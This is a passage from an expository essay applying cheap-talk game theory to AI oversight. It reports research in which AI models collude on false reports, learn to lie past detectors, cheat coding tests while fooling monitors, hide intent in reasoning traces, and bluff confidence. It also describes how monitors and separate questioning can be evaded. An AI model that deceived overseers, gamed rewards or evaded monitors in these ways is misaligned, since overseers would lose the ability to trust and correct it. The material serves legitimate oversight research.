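If the overseer questions the two models separately, the rule of believing the lower report works only if the models have not communicated. Suppose they agree to overstate the work by 0.12 each. The agent then gets its ideal outcome. The reviewer cannot raise the overseer's acceptance by reporting higher and would only lower it by reporting lower. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, so it needs no enforcement.

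Battaglini's scheme for two senders and two quantities is harder to defeat. In the earlier example, the agent reports the total of the code score x and the documentation score y, and wants only x overrated by 0.2. The reviewer reports x alone and wants both scores overrated by 0.2. Both would gain if the agent added 0.3 to the total and the reviewer added 0.2 to x. The overseer would then overrate x by 0.2 and y by 0.1, which would cut the agent's loss from 0.04 to 0.01 and the reviewer's from 0.08 to 0.01.

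But if the reviewer adds 0.2 to x, the agent does better by adding only 0.2 to the total, which leaves y correct. If the reviewer expects that, it does better by adding only 0.1 to x. Each keeps adjusting to the other until both report the truth. Talking beforehand is not enough to sustain this lie, so the two models would need some way to commit to it.

The condition for honesty is much stricter when agreements are binding. *Eliciting information from a committee* (Zapechelnyuk, 2013) shows that, under fairly general conditions, colluding experts will disclose everything only if the outcome is Pareto undominated for them, meaning no alternative would make some of them better off and none worse off. The two-question scheme fails this test because both models prefer the joint lie. An agent that wants more acceptance and a critic that wants less would pass the test when reporting on a single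 quantity, because any departure from the truth hurts one of them.

Even without collusion, people do not reliably reach the fully revealing outcome. In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) ran laboratory experiments on games where theory allows full revelation. Their subjects achieved it in certain settings, but usually transmitted only part of the information, and senders tended to exaggerate.

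Vaccari looks for a way to consult senders that yields honest reports even if they can first discuss their strategies without making binding agreements. In his model, senders lose something by lying, and the receiver chooses between two options. Consulting several senders privately can produce honest reports, but such discussions can undo this. Consulting them publicly also fails if they have similar biases. Of the simple arrangements he considers, only hearing two senders with opposed interests publicly, one after the other, works.

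The critic can keep the agent honest because the agent's report sets the standard of proof for the critic's. Suppose the overseer should accept work only if its quality is zero or higher. The agent gains 1 if she accepts, the critic gains 1 if she rejects, and each loses the difference between the quality it reports and the true quality. The agent reports first and claims 0.3. The overseer sides with the critic only if the critic reports a quality below −0.7. If the agent's claim is true, the critic would lose more than 1 by reporting a quality that low, so it doesn't try. If the true quality is −0.2, the critic loses only about 0.5 and wins. The agent can foresee this, so it has no reason to lie, and both tell the truth.

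This depends on how much a sender loses by lying. Vaccari notes that if senders lose nothing, they convey no information in any state where they all disagree with the receiver. A sender is then credible only when it recommends the option it is biased against, as when a critic recommends acceptance.

### One sender with two audiences

A model's statements may also reach two readers who make different decisions. Suppose an agent knows whether a task was hard or easy. A grader grades hard tasks more leniently, and a scheduler assigns more work to agents that find tasks easy. Farrell and Gibbons ask when a sender in this position can be honest with each reader in private, and when it can be honest with both in public.

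Each reader has two figures, one for each state, showing what the agent gains if that reader believes the truth rather than the opposite. The agent can be honest with one reader in private if neither of that reader's figures is negative. In public, it must tell both readers the same thing, so the two readers' figures are added for each state, and the agent can be honest if neither total is negative. The names of the cases below come from Farrell and Gibbons, and the figures are invented.

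| Case | Grader (hard, easy) | Scheduler (hard, easy) | Total (hard, easy) | Where the agent can be honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | everywhere |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | with the grader and in public |
| Mutual discipline | 2, −1 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | only in public |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 | only with the grader |
| No communication | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | nowhere |

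In the mutual discipline case, an agent that reports privately would always tell the grader that the task was hard and the scheduler that it was easy, so neither would learn anything. When both hear the same statement, the agent's incentives to overstate and understate the difficulty offset each other, and it tells the truth. This is a reason for overseers to share what they read. If a grader sees only the report and a safety team sees only the trace, the agent can tell each a convenient story, which it can't do if both see the report and the trace. In the subversion case, however, the agent is honest with the grader in private but stops being honest when the report is shared.

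Even where public honesty is possible, the agent may prefer to say nothing. Suppose that without information the grader assumes the task was hard and the scheduler assumes it was easy, which can be reasonable if each is trying to avoid a different mistake. In the mutual discipline case, the agent then gets 2 by saying nothing and only 1 by being honest, whether the task was hard or easy. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who has two candidates for one promotion and keeps both from leaving by not revealing which will get it.

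These results depend on the details of the game. In the two-state model, an agent that would be honest with each reader in private would also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allows three types of sender and finds cases where information flows in private but not in public. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that if the sender can certify its statements, mutual discipline disappears and information may flow only in private. An agent that can attach verifiable logs to some of its claims may therefore need different treatment from one that can only talk.

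### Shared weights and shared biases

Whether two models have the same bias depends on where the bias comes from. If training has given a model a general bias toward getting AI work accepted, a second copy with the same weights (the numbers that training sets) will have that bias too. The pair then resembles Krishna and Morgan's experts with similar biases, and the two-question scheme won't help either. If each copy instead acts only to score well in its own role, their biases can differ. A copy rewarded for finding faults has little incentive to protect the agent whose work it reviews. Models from different developers may still share a bias if their training rewarded the same things, such as work that looks complete.

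The two-question scheme works only if the models have no binding agreement, and shared weights can act as one. In that example, the return to honesty required each model to adjust to the other's behaviour. If one set of weights plays both roles and training rewards them jointly, training favours the pair of answers with the best total, which in the example is the joint lie. If training rewards each role for its own result, it pushes each answer towards the best reply to the other, and the pair towards honesty. This is inferred from the theory, and whether trained models behave this way is an empirical question.

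### What a common story requires

Critics of this argument can reply that keeping a false account consistent across channels takes coordination, which requires a shared plan, a memory of what the other channel contains, or a signal that both senders can see. A model that can still see its own trace when it writes its report has such a memory. A reviewer that reads the agent's report before inspecting the work shares that report with the agent as a common signal. Two copies in separate sessions, with no shared files and no access to each other's text, have neither such a memory nor a common signal.

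Separate copies of a model can agree on a simple story without planning it, so if two copies both say "nothing went wrong", their agreement is weak evidence. Details are harder to match. Suppose each copy falsely claims to have run some tests, and the overseer asks them separately the same three questions, each with five plausible answers. If they guess at random, all three answers match once in 125 times. But copies of the same model tend to make the same guesses. If both copies favour the same answer to each question, and each gives it 60% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other four, all three answers match about 6% of the time, eight times as often. Separate questioning is still useful, but less so than with two unrelated witnesses.

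Senders with the same aims may be able to coordinate without talking. Ali and Bohren's *Should Straw Polls Be Banned?* studies a committee of experts who agree with each other but not with the decision-maker they advise. If the committee plays the equilibrium it likes best, and she must decide by whether enough members vote for a policy, she gains nothing by forbidding them to confer. She can gain from a ban in some cases if she can choose the equilibrium or use a different kind of rule, such as one that treats some members' votes differently from others'.

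Developers also cannot assume that separate sessions stay separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. This shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale, but not that they agreed on false self-reports to give their overseers. Some of the findings come close, since agents jointly tried to mislead an automated scorer, and roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages.

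## The case that training against a channel destroys its evidence

A model that has to work out a false account for itself needs a plan or a shared signal to keep it consistent, but training can make the model's channels agree without a plan. Suppose a developer lowers the coding agent's reward whenever a probe flags its report. An honest report avoids the penalty, and so does a false report that the probe misses. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever got an above-average reward, and the reward doesn't depend on why the probe didn't flag the report.

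What the agent learns then depends on which kinds of report it produces during training and how much reward each kind receives. If false reports bring more approval and a few of them escape the probe, the agent can learn to write more reports like those few. Under training, the detection rate therefore depends on which lies the agent has learned to tell, as well as on the monitor. The deterrence argument left this out by treating the rate as a fixed property of the monitor.

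### A lie detector in the training labels

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when training of this kind produces honesty rather than better lies. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example gives an assistant background facts and a question about them, along with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background facts. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

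The experiment imitates a developer who has cheap labellers, who prefer a lie when they don't recognise it, and expensive ones, who always recognise it. The expensive labellers check 5% of the examples, and the developer trains a lie detector on the results. After that they see only the answers that the detector flags. The detector is a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with fixed rewards:

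- an undetected lie earns 2;
- a truthful answer earns 1;
- a detected lie earns −1.

Under the paper's formula for turning rewards into preferences, the labels favour an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie over the truth about 12% of the time. The paper gives 5% for the detected lie, which doesn't follow from the formula.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, and the model cannot change that share, a lie earns on average

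−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

When t is above 1/3, this is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth. At a detection rate of 80%, the average reward for a lie is −0.4, so even a fairly poor detector seems good enough.

Some lies are harder to detect than others. Suppose the detector catches seven in eight lies 90% of the time and the eighth only 10% of the time. The overall detection rate is still 80%, but on average the common kind of lie earns −0.7 and the rare kind earns 1.7, which is more than telling the truth earns. If training can act on the difference between the two kinds, it will remove the common kind and make the rare kind more frequent, and the detection rate will fall to 10%.

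Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training on the labels. In on-policy training, the model writes eight new answers to each question, and a reward model (a second network trained to predict the labels) scores them. In off-policy training, the model learns from the prewritten pairs of answers without generating its own.

On-policy training can exploit differences between lies because it compares the model's own attempts with one another. Suppose a group of eight answers has five truths, two lies that the detector catches and one that it misses. If the reward model correctly gives each truth 1, each caught lie −1 and the missed lie 2, the average reward is 0.625. The missed lie is 1.375 above that average and each truth is only 0.375 above it, so training reinforces the missed lie more than three times as strongly as any single truth. This can matter even when missed lies are uncommon.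 If the model lies in 10% of its answers and the detector misses a fifth of those lies, about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one missed lie.

The results fit this account. Models trained on-policy lied in more than 85% of their answers once the detector's true positive rate (the share of lies it flags) fell below roughly 70 to 75%, while models trained off-policy lied in less than 25% at realistic detection rates. Three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions, show this difference.

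| Training | Detection rate | Average reward for a lie, by 2 − 3t | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

The values in the third column are based on the assumption that the model keeps telling the kinds of lie found in the dataset. They are all below 1, which predicts honesty in every row, but that prediction is badly wrong in the middle row.

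A more sensitive detector helps partly because it leaves few missed lies in the labels, so the reward model has little from which to learn how they differ from the lies that were caught. Cundy and Gleave also tried a reward model that learned from the exact rewards, as a stand-in for a more capable one. The resulting models lied more at a given detection rate. They lied in about 90% of answers when the detector caught 70% of lies, and in about 25% when it caught 88%. This suggests that a sensitive detector would help less with larger reward models, which need fewer examples to learn a pattern. However, the detector itself improved with model size. The chance that it scored a random lie above a random truth rose from 98.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 99.5% for one with 70 billion.

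Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts from its starting point, and the strength of this penalty also mattered. With a detection rate of around 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies under a weak penalty, but strengthening it brought lying down towards zero. With a detection rate of around 90%, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty works only because the starting model was already fairly honest, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that frontier developers could use a strong one, since training for reasoning models uses increasingly weak penalties.

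Some evidence remained even in the deceptive models. Many lies from the model in the table's middle row scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. An overseer who suspected something was wrong could have caught them by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

Developers have a reason to run this risk, because a detector can make the same amount of expensive review more effective against lying. If one answer in ten is a lie, Cundy and Gleave estimate that a detector needs about 18,000 expensive labels for 120,000 answers. With the same number of labels spent on random checks, the average reward for a lie would be about 1.5, higher than the reward for the truth. With the detector, it falls to −0.4, as long as the model doesn't adapt. Another variant skips the expensive review and penalises every flagged answer directly. In preliminary runs, it worked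 about as well at detection rates of 80 to 90%, but lying rose again above 90%, where false alarms on honest answers become common. Cundy and Gleave suspect that those false alarms give the reward model extra information about the detector.

All of this comes from one dataset and simulated labellers, so the 70% figure shouldn't be applied to other systems. The factors that determine the outcome look more general. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites a later study by Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained models on coding tasks against activation probes and also found that the outcome depends on the strength of the detector, of the penalty and of the pull towards the original model.

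### What a clean record can mean

An overseer who has trained a model against a monitor will usually see fewer flags afterwards, whether the model became more honest or better at evading the monitor. Suppose the monitor still flags 5% of true reports but now flags only 3% of false ones. If training made the model more honest, so that it lies in 5% of its reports, the monitor flags 4.9% of all reports. If training made it evasive, so that it lies in 90%, the monitor flags 3.2%, slightly fewer than for the more honest model.

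A clean score also no longer adds anything to a self-report. In the earlier example, it raised an overseer's confidence in a claim from 80% to 95%, but at these new rates it leaves her confidence just under 80%.

Zhou and Tao produced a case of this ambiguity. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems with one visible test and two hidden ones. The reward came from the visible test, so the model could cheat by writing code that passed it without solving the problem. They added a monitor's score as a penalty. Two of the monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, on the theory that a cheat is available from the start. One measured this at five points in the trace, the other at one. The third was a probe on the model's activations. All three had already passed a test on recorded data, though not by a wide margin, ranking a cheat above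 an honest solution 73 to 78% of the time.

Each monitor got three training runs, which differed only in their random seed. Below, "cheating" means passing the visible test but failing a hidden one.

| Monitor in the reward | Median score after training | Cheating in the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Early commitment, five points | 0 in every run | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early commitment, one point | 0 in every run | 93%, 13%, 9% |
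| Probe | almost 0 in every run | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| None (one run) | not applicable | 98% |

The early-commitment monitors gave the same median score to a model that cheated 9% of the time and to one that cheated 94% of the time. Average scores were no more reliable, and on the single-point monitor, the run that cheated 94% of the time had the lowest average of the three runs. A low score meant that the model had settled on its answer late, which can happen even when the answer is a cheat.

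The probe failed because the training software read it in the wrong place. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the model's code, but the software read it after a scripted exchange that asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and supplied the answer "Yes". The score there was near zero from the first recorded step, before the model could have learned anything from the penalty. These runs therefore provide no evidence about learned evasion, but they do show that a developer can mistake a low score from a badly placed probe for good behavior.

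Three runs per monitor are enough to show that both outcomes can occur, but too few to show how often. The penalty was also unusually easy to satisfy, since it depended only on how a response compared with other responses to the same problem, and the pull towards the original model was weak. Zhou and Tao claim only that cheating had not taken over in the three better runs by the time training stopped, not that those runs were under control.

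Only the hidden tests distinguished the runs. In the better runs, 70 to 79% of the solutions that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the others. An overseer can usually run hidden tests on code, but she has no similar check for a model's claim that its aims match hers. If the model had been trained against a probe, a clean record on that probe would be very hard to interpret.

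Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping an extra monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training. This helps only if the two monitors miss different lies. Zhou and Tao cite work by McGuinness and colleagues in which models that learned to evade some activation monitors also evaded others they had not encountered in training.

### Rewards that never see the trace

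In March 2025, OpenAI reported that when developers directly apply strong supervision to a model's reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding only the final output should protect the trace. If training rewards correct answers however the model reached them, the only pressure on the reasoning is to be useful. The trace may still contain things that the reward discourages in the output, such as an intention to cheat. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) adds that a trace may set out a wrong derivation even when the model needs that trace to reach the answer.

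Korbak and colleagues also list ways in which pressure can reach a trace that no grader reads:

- The same weights usually write the trace and the output, so training the output to look good can change how the model reasons as well.
- People who rate outputs may see the traces, and their preferences then pass into a reward model that never sees one.
- A developer may use traces to find cheats and repair the training environment, which over many training runs favours models whose cheats don't show.

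Zhou and Tao cite an experimental result from Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, who found that supervising only a model's outputs can lead it to obscure its reasoning, and that this behavior can carry over to other tasks.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, study a more ordinary fault, a reward for something other than what the model is instructed to do. They trained three open models on three tasks, each with a correct reward and a faulty one, neither of which depended on the trace. The first task was to keep within a word limit, and the faulty reward favoured exceeding it. In the second, the model scored pairs of answers that people liked equally, and the faulty reward favoured whichever came from a Gemini model. In the third, the model wrote code, and the faulty reward favoured programs that passed some tests and failed others.

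By the end, the models with faulty rewards produced the wrong behaviour in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the models with correct rewards. A monitor that read the instructions and the trace flagged only 18% of the bad cases. The traces mostly kept discussing the stated task. A model could reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times as much. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. Using a much stronger monitor barely helped, and on the Gemini task it caught no more cases.

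These models may not have learned to conceal anything. Writing too much, or preferring one of two answers, takes no planning, so the models could do it without mentioning it in their reasoning. A cheat that required several steps of thought might have left more in the trace. Even with the word limit removed from the instructions, so that the reward no longer contradicted them, the trace remained uninformative in two of the three models. It was more useful in the third only because that model listed the many topics it was about to cover. An unintentional omission is as damaging as concealment to an overseer who relies on the trace to check a self-report.

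Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what the reward favours. A second language model infers this by comparing high- and low-scoring outputs from a first training run. It might infer, for example, that the reward favours Gemini's answers regardless of quality. A new run adds this description to half of the prompts, and the model learns to mention it in its reasoning even when the prompt leaves it out. The monitor then flagged 85% of the bad cases instead of 18%. The method mainly exposes the bad behaviour, which fell only from 87% to 79%. It also caused more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward, particularly on the Gemini task.

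Training can make a reasoning trace less informative even when no reward is involved. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reproduces a model that Haskins and colleagues first built by training on invented documents. The documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor that reads its reasoning and would have it shut down. The model denied the defect in about 56% of the conversations where there was one. Although none of the documents contained an example of obscured reasoning, a monitor reading the trace recognised only 40% of those denials. The game theory of cheap talk would predict something like this, since a sender's incentives change once it knows who is reading.

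### Leaving a channel out of the reward

If training against a channel spoils it as evidence, a developer can read the channel without training on it. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how monitorable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding what to train and deploy. For example, if monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

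They do not ask for a firm rule, because supervising the reasoning directly might make models safer. They think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for much better alignment. They are also undecided about showing reasoning traces to users. Users could report problems, but complaints about ugly reasoning would pressure the developer to make it look safe.

A channel left out of the reward also can't deter lying during training, because the model isn't penalized for the lies it exposes. An overseer can recover some of that deterrence by training against one monitor and reserving another as evidence, but training against the first may spoil the second. Developers reward confessions directly, so training could spoil those as evidence too if a weak judge decides which ones are honest.

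Developers have accidentally broken the rule. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's May 2026 disclosure that the automated graders that set the reward could see the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI found the errors after building a system to detect them automatically. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of training episodes.

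OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. But both measurements could miss a small, specific change. If a model mentioned power-seeking aims in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its scores only in those cases, the penalty would apply to 15 in every million attempts overall (the review's own figure is ten times too high). That is far too few to noticeably change an average, but in a training run as large as OpenAI's, it might still teach the model to leave such aims out of its reasoning.

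Redwood Research tentatively put the chance that grading the reasoning had suppressed signs of this kind at 3%. It expects that a monitor could still catch such a model planning a harmful act, because the rest of the model's reasoning would be unchanged. But the overseer would lose evidence about the model's aims, which is what they most need to judge a statement like "I am aligned". The review also said that OpenAI's case would not convince anyone who assumes the company chose its evidence to reassure. This puts outsiders in much the same position as someone reading a model's self-report.

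Keeping graders away from the trace may not be enough. Redwood Research thinks pressure from rewards on outputs and training new models on text from older ones could plausibly matter more than small accidents in which graders see the trace. It warns companies and activists against focusing too much on preventing that exposure.

The rule is hardest to keep when the trace contains something useful. Suppose a developer has ten candidate models. Three are honest, six cheat and admit it in their reasoning, and one cheats without revealing it in its trace. Discarding the six is sensible because it raises the honest share from 30% to 75%, but it also raises the share of hidden cheaters from 10% to 25%. Reading traces would have exposed six of the seven cheating models before the six were discarded, but it exposes none afterward. Discarding models once applies much less pressure than a penalty on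 millions of responses. But a developer who does this with every new generation of models, and copies the survivors, is slowly training against the trace.

If a developer never acted on the trace, it would be worthless as evidence. She needs to use it for some purposes, such as blocking a dangerous action or deciding what to investigate, but not for others, such as penalizing the model in training. This resembles the earlier problem of an overseer who promises not to look at a signal. The promise is hardest to keep when the trace reveals serious misconduct and a penalty looks like the quickest fix.

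### Training a trace to stay informative

Anwar and colleagues suggest training the model to keep its trace informative even while other pressures act on it. As before, X is the prompt, Z the trace and Y the property that the overseer cares about, and O is now the output. She often can't say in advance what Y will be, so they reward the information that the trace carries about the whole output. When the output settles Y, this splits into two parts:

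I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

A monitor needs the first part on the right. The second part covers everything else about the output, such as variable names in a program. Raising the total could raise only the second part, so the method relies on the assumption that a generally informative trace will also be informative about misconduct.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses this to repair damaged models. It samples several traces for each prompt and rewards a trace for making its own output more likely than the other traces do. The reward doesn't include any monitor's verdict, so the model gets no information about how to evade a monitor. A second term discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given trace. Without it, the model might raise its reward by giving its words meanings that no outside reader could follow.

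The method's hardest test was a small coding model that had already learned to evade a monitor. It cheated in 86% of its programs, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. After the repair, the model cheated in 27% of its programs and the monitor caught 37% of the cheats, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the second term, the monitor caught 55% of the cheats, but false alarms rose to 20%. In the model trained on documents about monitoring, the repair cut denials from 56% to 25% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor recognised 93% of the remaining denials.

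Much of the coding model's improvement came from changed behaviour. The share of programs that passed every test rose from 11% to 49%, mainly because the model wrote more of the kinds of traces that had led to correct code all along. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheats. The researchers had also damaged these models deliberately. They have not yet tested the method on a failure that arose by itself in a stronger agent, or checked whether the repair would survive further training against a monitor.

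## Whether language models behave like the strategic senders of the theory

The models in these training experiments changed what they wrote because rewards or documents had changed their weights. The arguments about deterrence, crowding out and aligned stories assume more specifically that a model chooses its words according to how the overseer will respond. Several recent studies test this assumption by giving language models a payoff and letting them communicate.

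### Eight models in the Crawford-Sobel game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as senders in the Crawford-Sobel game, where theory predicts that a biased sender will reveal only a coarse interval containing the state. Each prompt gave the model the exact state, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed honesty. The benchmark logged 39,569 calls, including follow-up conditions.

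The models revealed far more than the theory allows. The table shows how informative their messages were, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

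The models added their bias to the true state and reported the result instead of an interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows this can subtract the bias, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. Telling the models to maximise their payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference.

Almost every figure was false whenever the bias was above zero, so this isn't honesty in the ordinary sense, but it is hard to tell what explains it. A model might add the bias because the prompt describes the action it should want. A self-interested sender would do the same if it expected the receiver to believe every figure. In Kartik's model, where lying carries a penalty, the sender also adds exactly b when the cost parameter k is 1 and the receiver corrects for the exaggeration.

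At a bias of 0.12, a prompt stating that the receiver subtracts 0.12 from every claim would help separate these explanations. A sender that cared only about the outcome would add 0.24, while Kartik's sender and a model that adds its bias out of habit would both still add 0.12.

The models also had no reason to be vague in this game. The receiver was a program that learned from the collected messages how to estimate the state. With that receiver, a biased sender loses less by revealing the state than by naming the equilibrium interval. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what these models would do when vagueness benefits the sender. They cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which learning agents played the same game and tended to reveal less as the bias grew. Training in the game may therefore produce behaviour that prompting does not.

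The paper is a preprint. The bias was a number in a prompt, so the results show how models handle a payoff that an experimenter assigns them. That payoff may have little to do with any aims they acquired in training.

### What the models could do with a hint

In another condition, the prompt told each model how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20 to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models never exceeded 0.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, at 84% or more for every bias, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65 to 80%.

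This could mean that the reasoning models worked out the equilibrium, or that they recalled a standard formula and filled in the number. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tried to find out which by giving the models a number of intervals that was two too high, so that no equilibrium existed. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction in 9 to 35% of its messages and stated an interval from the true equilibrium. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 tended to reply with only a label such as "Interval 9", which follows the instruction but doesn't show whether the model noticed the problem.

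For the models that used it, the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias and made the messages less informative in 30. The reasoning models correctly stated both sides' ideal actions in 41 of 45 test questions, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they had not used intervals before the hint.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues nearly published the opposite conclusion about the reasoning models. Their original program read the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from those numbers to the states. This worked while every message was a plain number. After the hint, the program read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and placed both on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the program scored it as a sender with two intervals and an informativeness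 of 0.17.

The corrected program decodes each format separately and gives six intervals and 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. The researchers also added a check that involves no fitting and instead extracts the stated interval from the text and compares it with the true equilibrium. The percentages above come from this check. The error illustrates the gap that Anwar and colleagues describe between the information in a channel and what a real monitor extracts from it. An overseer who scores self-reports with a program could easily conclude that the reports are uninformative when the fault is in the program.

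### A payoff for seeming confident

An exaggeration is harder to correct for when the model has only a few possible messages. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that reports either high or low confidence before a user decides whether to delegate a task to it. The agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails the task. The user sees the outcome only if she delegates, and she uses it to decide whether to trust the agent in a second round.

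Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game. If the user expected honesty, she would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a confident report. A dishonest agent could then claim high confidence on a task it expected to fail and lose none of its reputation.

Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so it could not be overconfident by mistake. They varied what the user believed about the agent's honesty and ability, and how much the agent valued the current fee over the next one. Across 100 combinations of these settings, the model claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. If both kinds of task were equally common, the model's reports would provide about 0.22 bits of information about which kind the user faced, compared with one bit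 from honest reports.

When asked to estimate its payoff from each report, the model chose the one with the higher estimate 95% of the time. But it underestimated the chance that the user would delegate after a confident report, putting it at 68% on average in cases where delegation was certain. Where the theory predicts that the agent always bluffs, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It also bluffed less when future payoffs counted for more, even where one failure could not have ended the user's trust.

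The effect also appeared on real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and by 0.192 in it. The gap between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones fell from 0.285 to 0.139, which made it harder for the user to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that, in the simpler version, a user who trusted the model's reports would lose 68% of what she could gain from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model reports could recover only 29% of that loss, because the model gives the same confident report for both good and bad prospects. In the Crawford-Sobel benchmark, by contrast, such a user could subtract the bias and lose very little. The difference is probably partly due to the format, since a model that must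 choose between two words cannot inflate its report by a fixed 0.12. An overseer should therefore prefer a numerical estimate to a pass or a fail, at least from a model that exaggerates by a steady amount.

### Claims that a receiver can partly check

Neither game lets the receiver check a claim before acting. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces one that does. The sender knows the values of 12 or 24 attributes of, for example, a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It chooses which to mention and adds a short statement. The receiver can check half of the attributes, but it gets only a few checks, and each one lowers its payoff. Making claims also reduces the sender's payoff, and if a perfectly reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion.

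Five models played both roles in 30 versions of the game, with 90 rounds for each pairing at each size. The table shows how they behaved as senders in the 12-attribute versions. Omission is the share of attributes left out, weighted by importance. Fabrication is how far claims departed from the truth on attributes the receiver could check, and exaggeration is the same measure for attributes the receiver could not check.

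| Sender | Omission | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Not all the models lied, and lying didn't reliably help them earn more. GPT-4.1 mini, the only one of the five that doesn't reason before answering, made no false claims and still earned more than Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 mini fabricated very little and did as well as Grok, which fabricated much more. Kimi's approach worked less well with 24 attributes, where receivers caught its fabrications more often.

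The result most relevant to oversight comes from a smaller comparison in which Grok wrote to GPT-5 mini under three sets of rules. With no checks and no cost for making claims, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of anything Grok mentioned, Grok almost never fabricated, but it left out more of the unfavourable attributes. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under automatic checking and least accurate with no checks.

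This supports the deterrence argument, since a sender facing checks made fewer false claims and the receiver ended up better informed. The increase in omissions also fits the earlier warning about monitors that detect only literal falsehoods. But the result comes from one pair of models, and the version without checks also deducted nothing from the sender's payoff for making claims, which by itself would encourage more of them. Much of the sender's behaviour also came from the prompts, which listed the available checks and the penalty for a contradicted claim, and instructed the sender to communicate persuasively to maximise its payoff.

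### Talk between agents in repeated games

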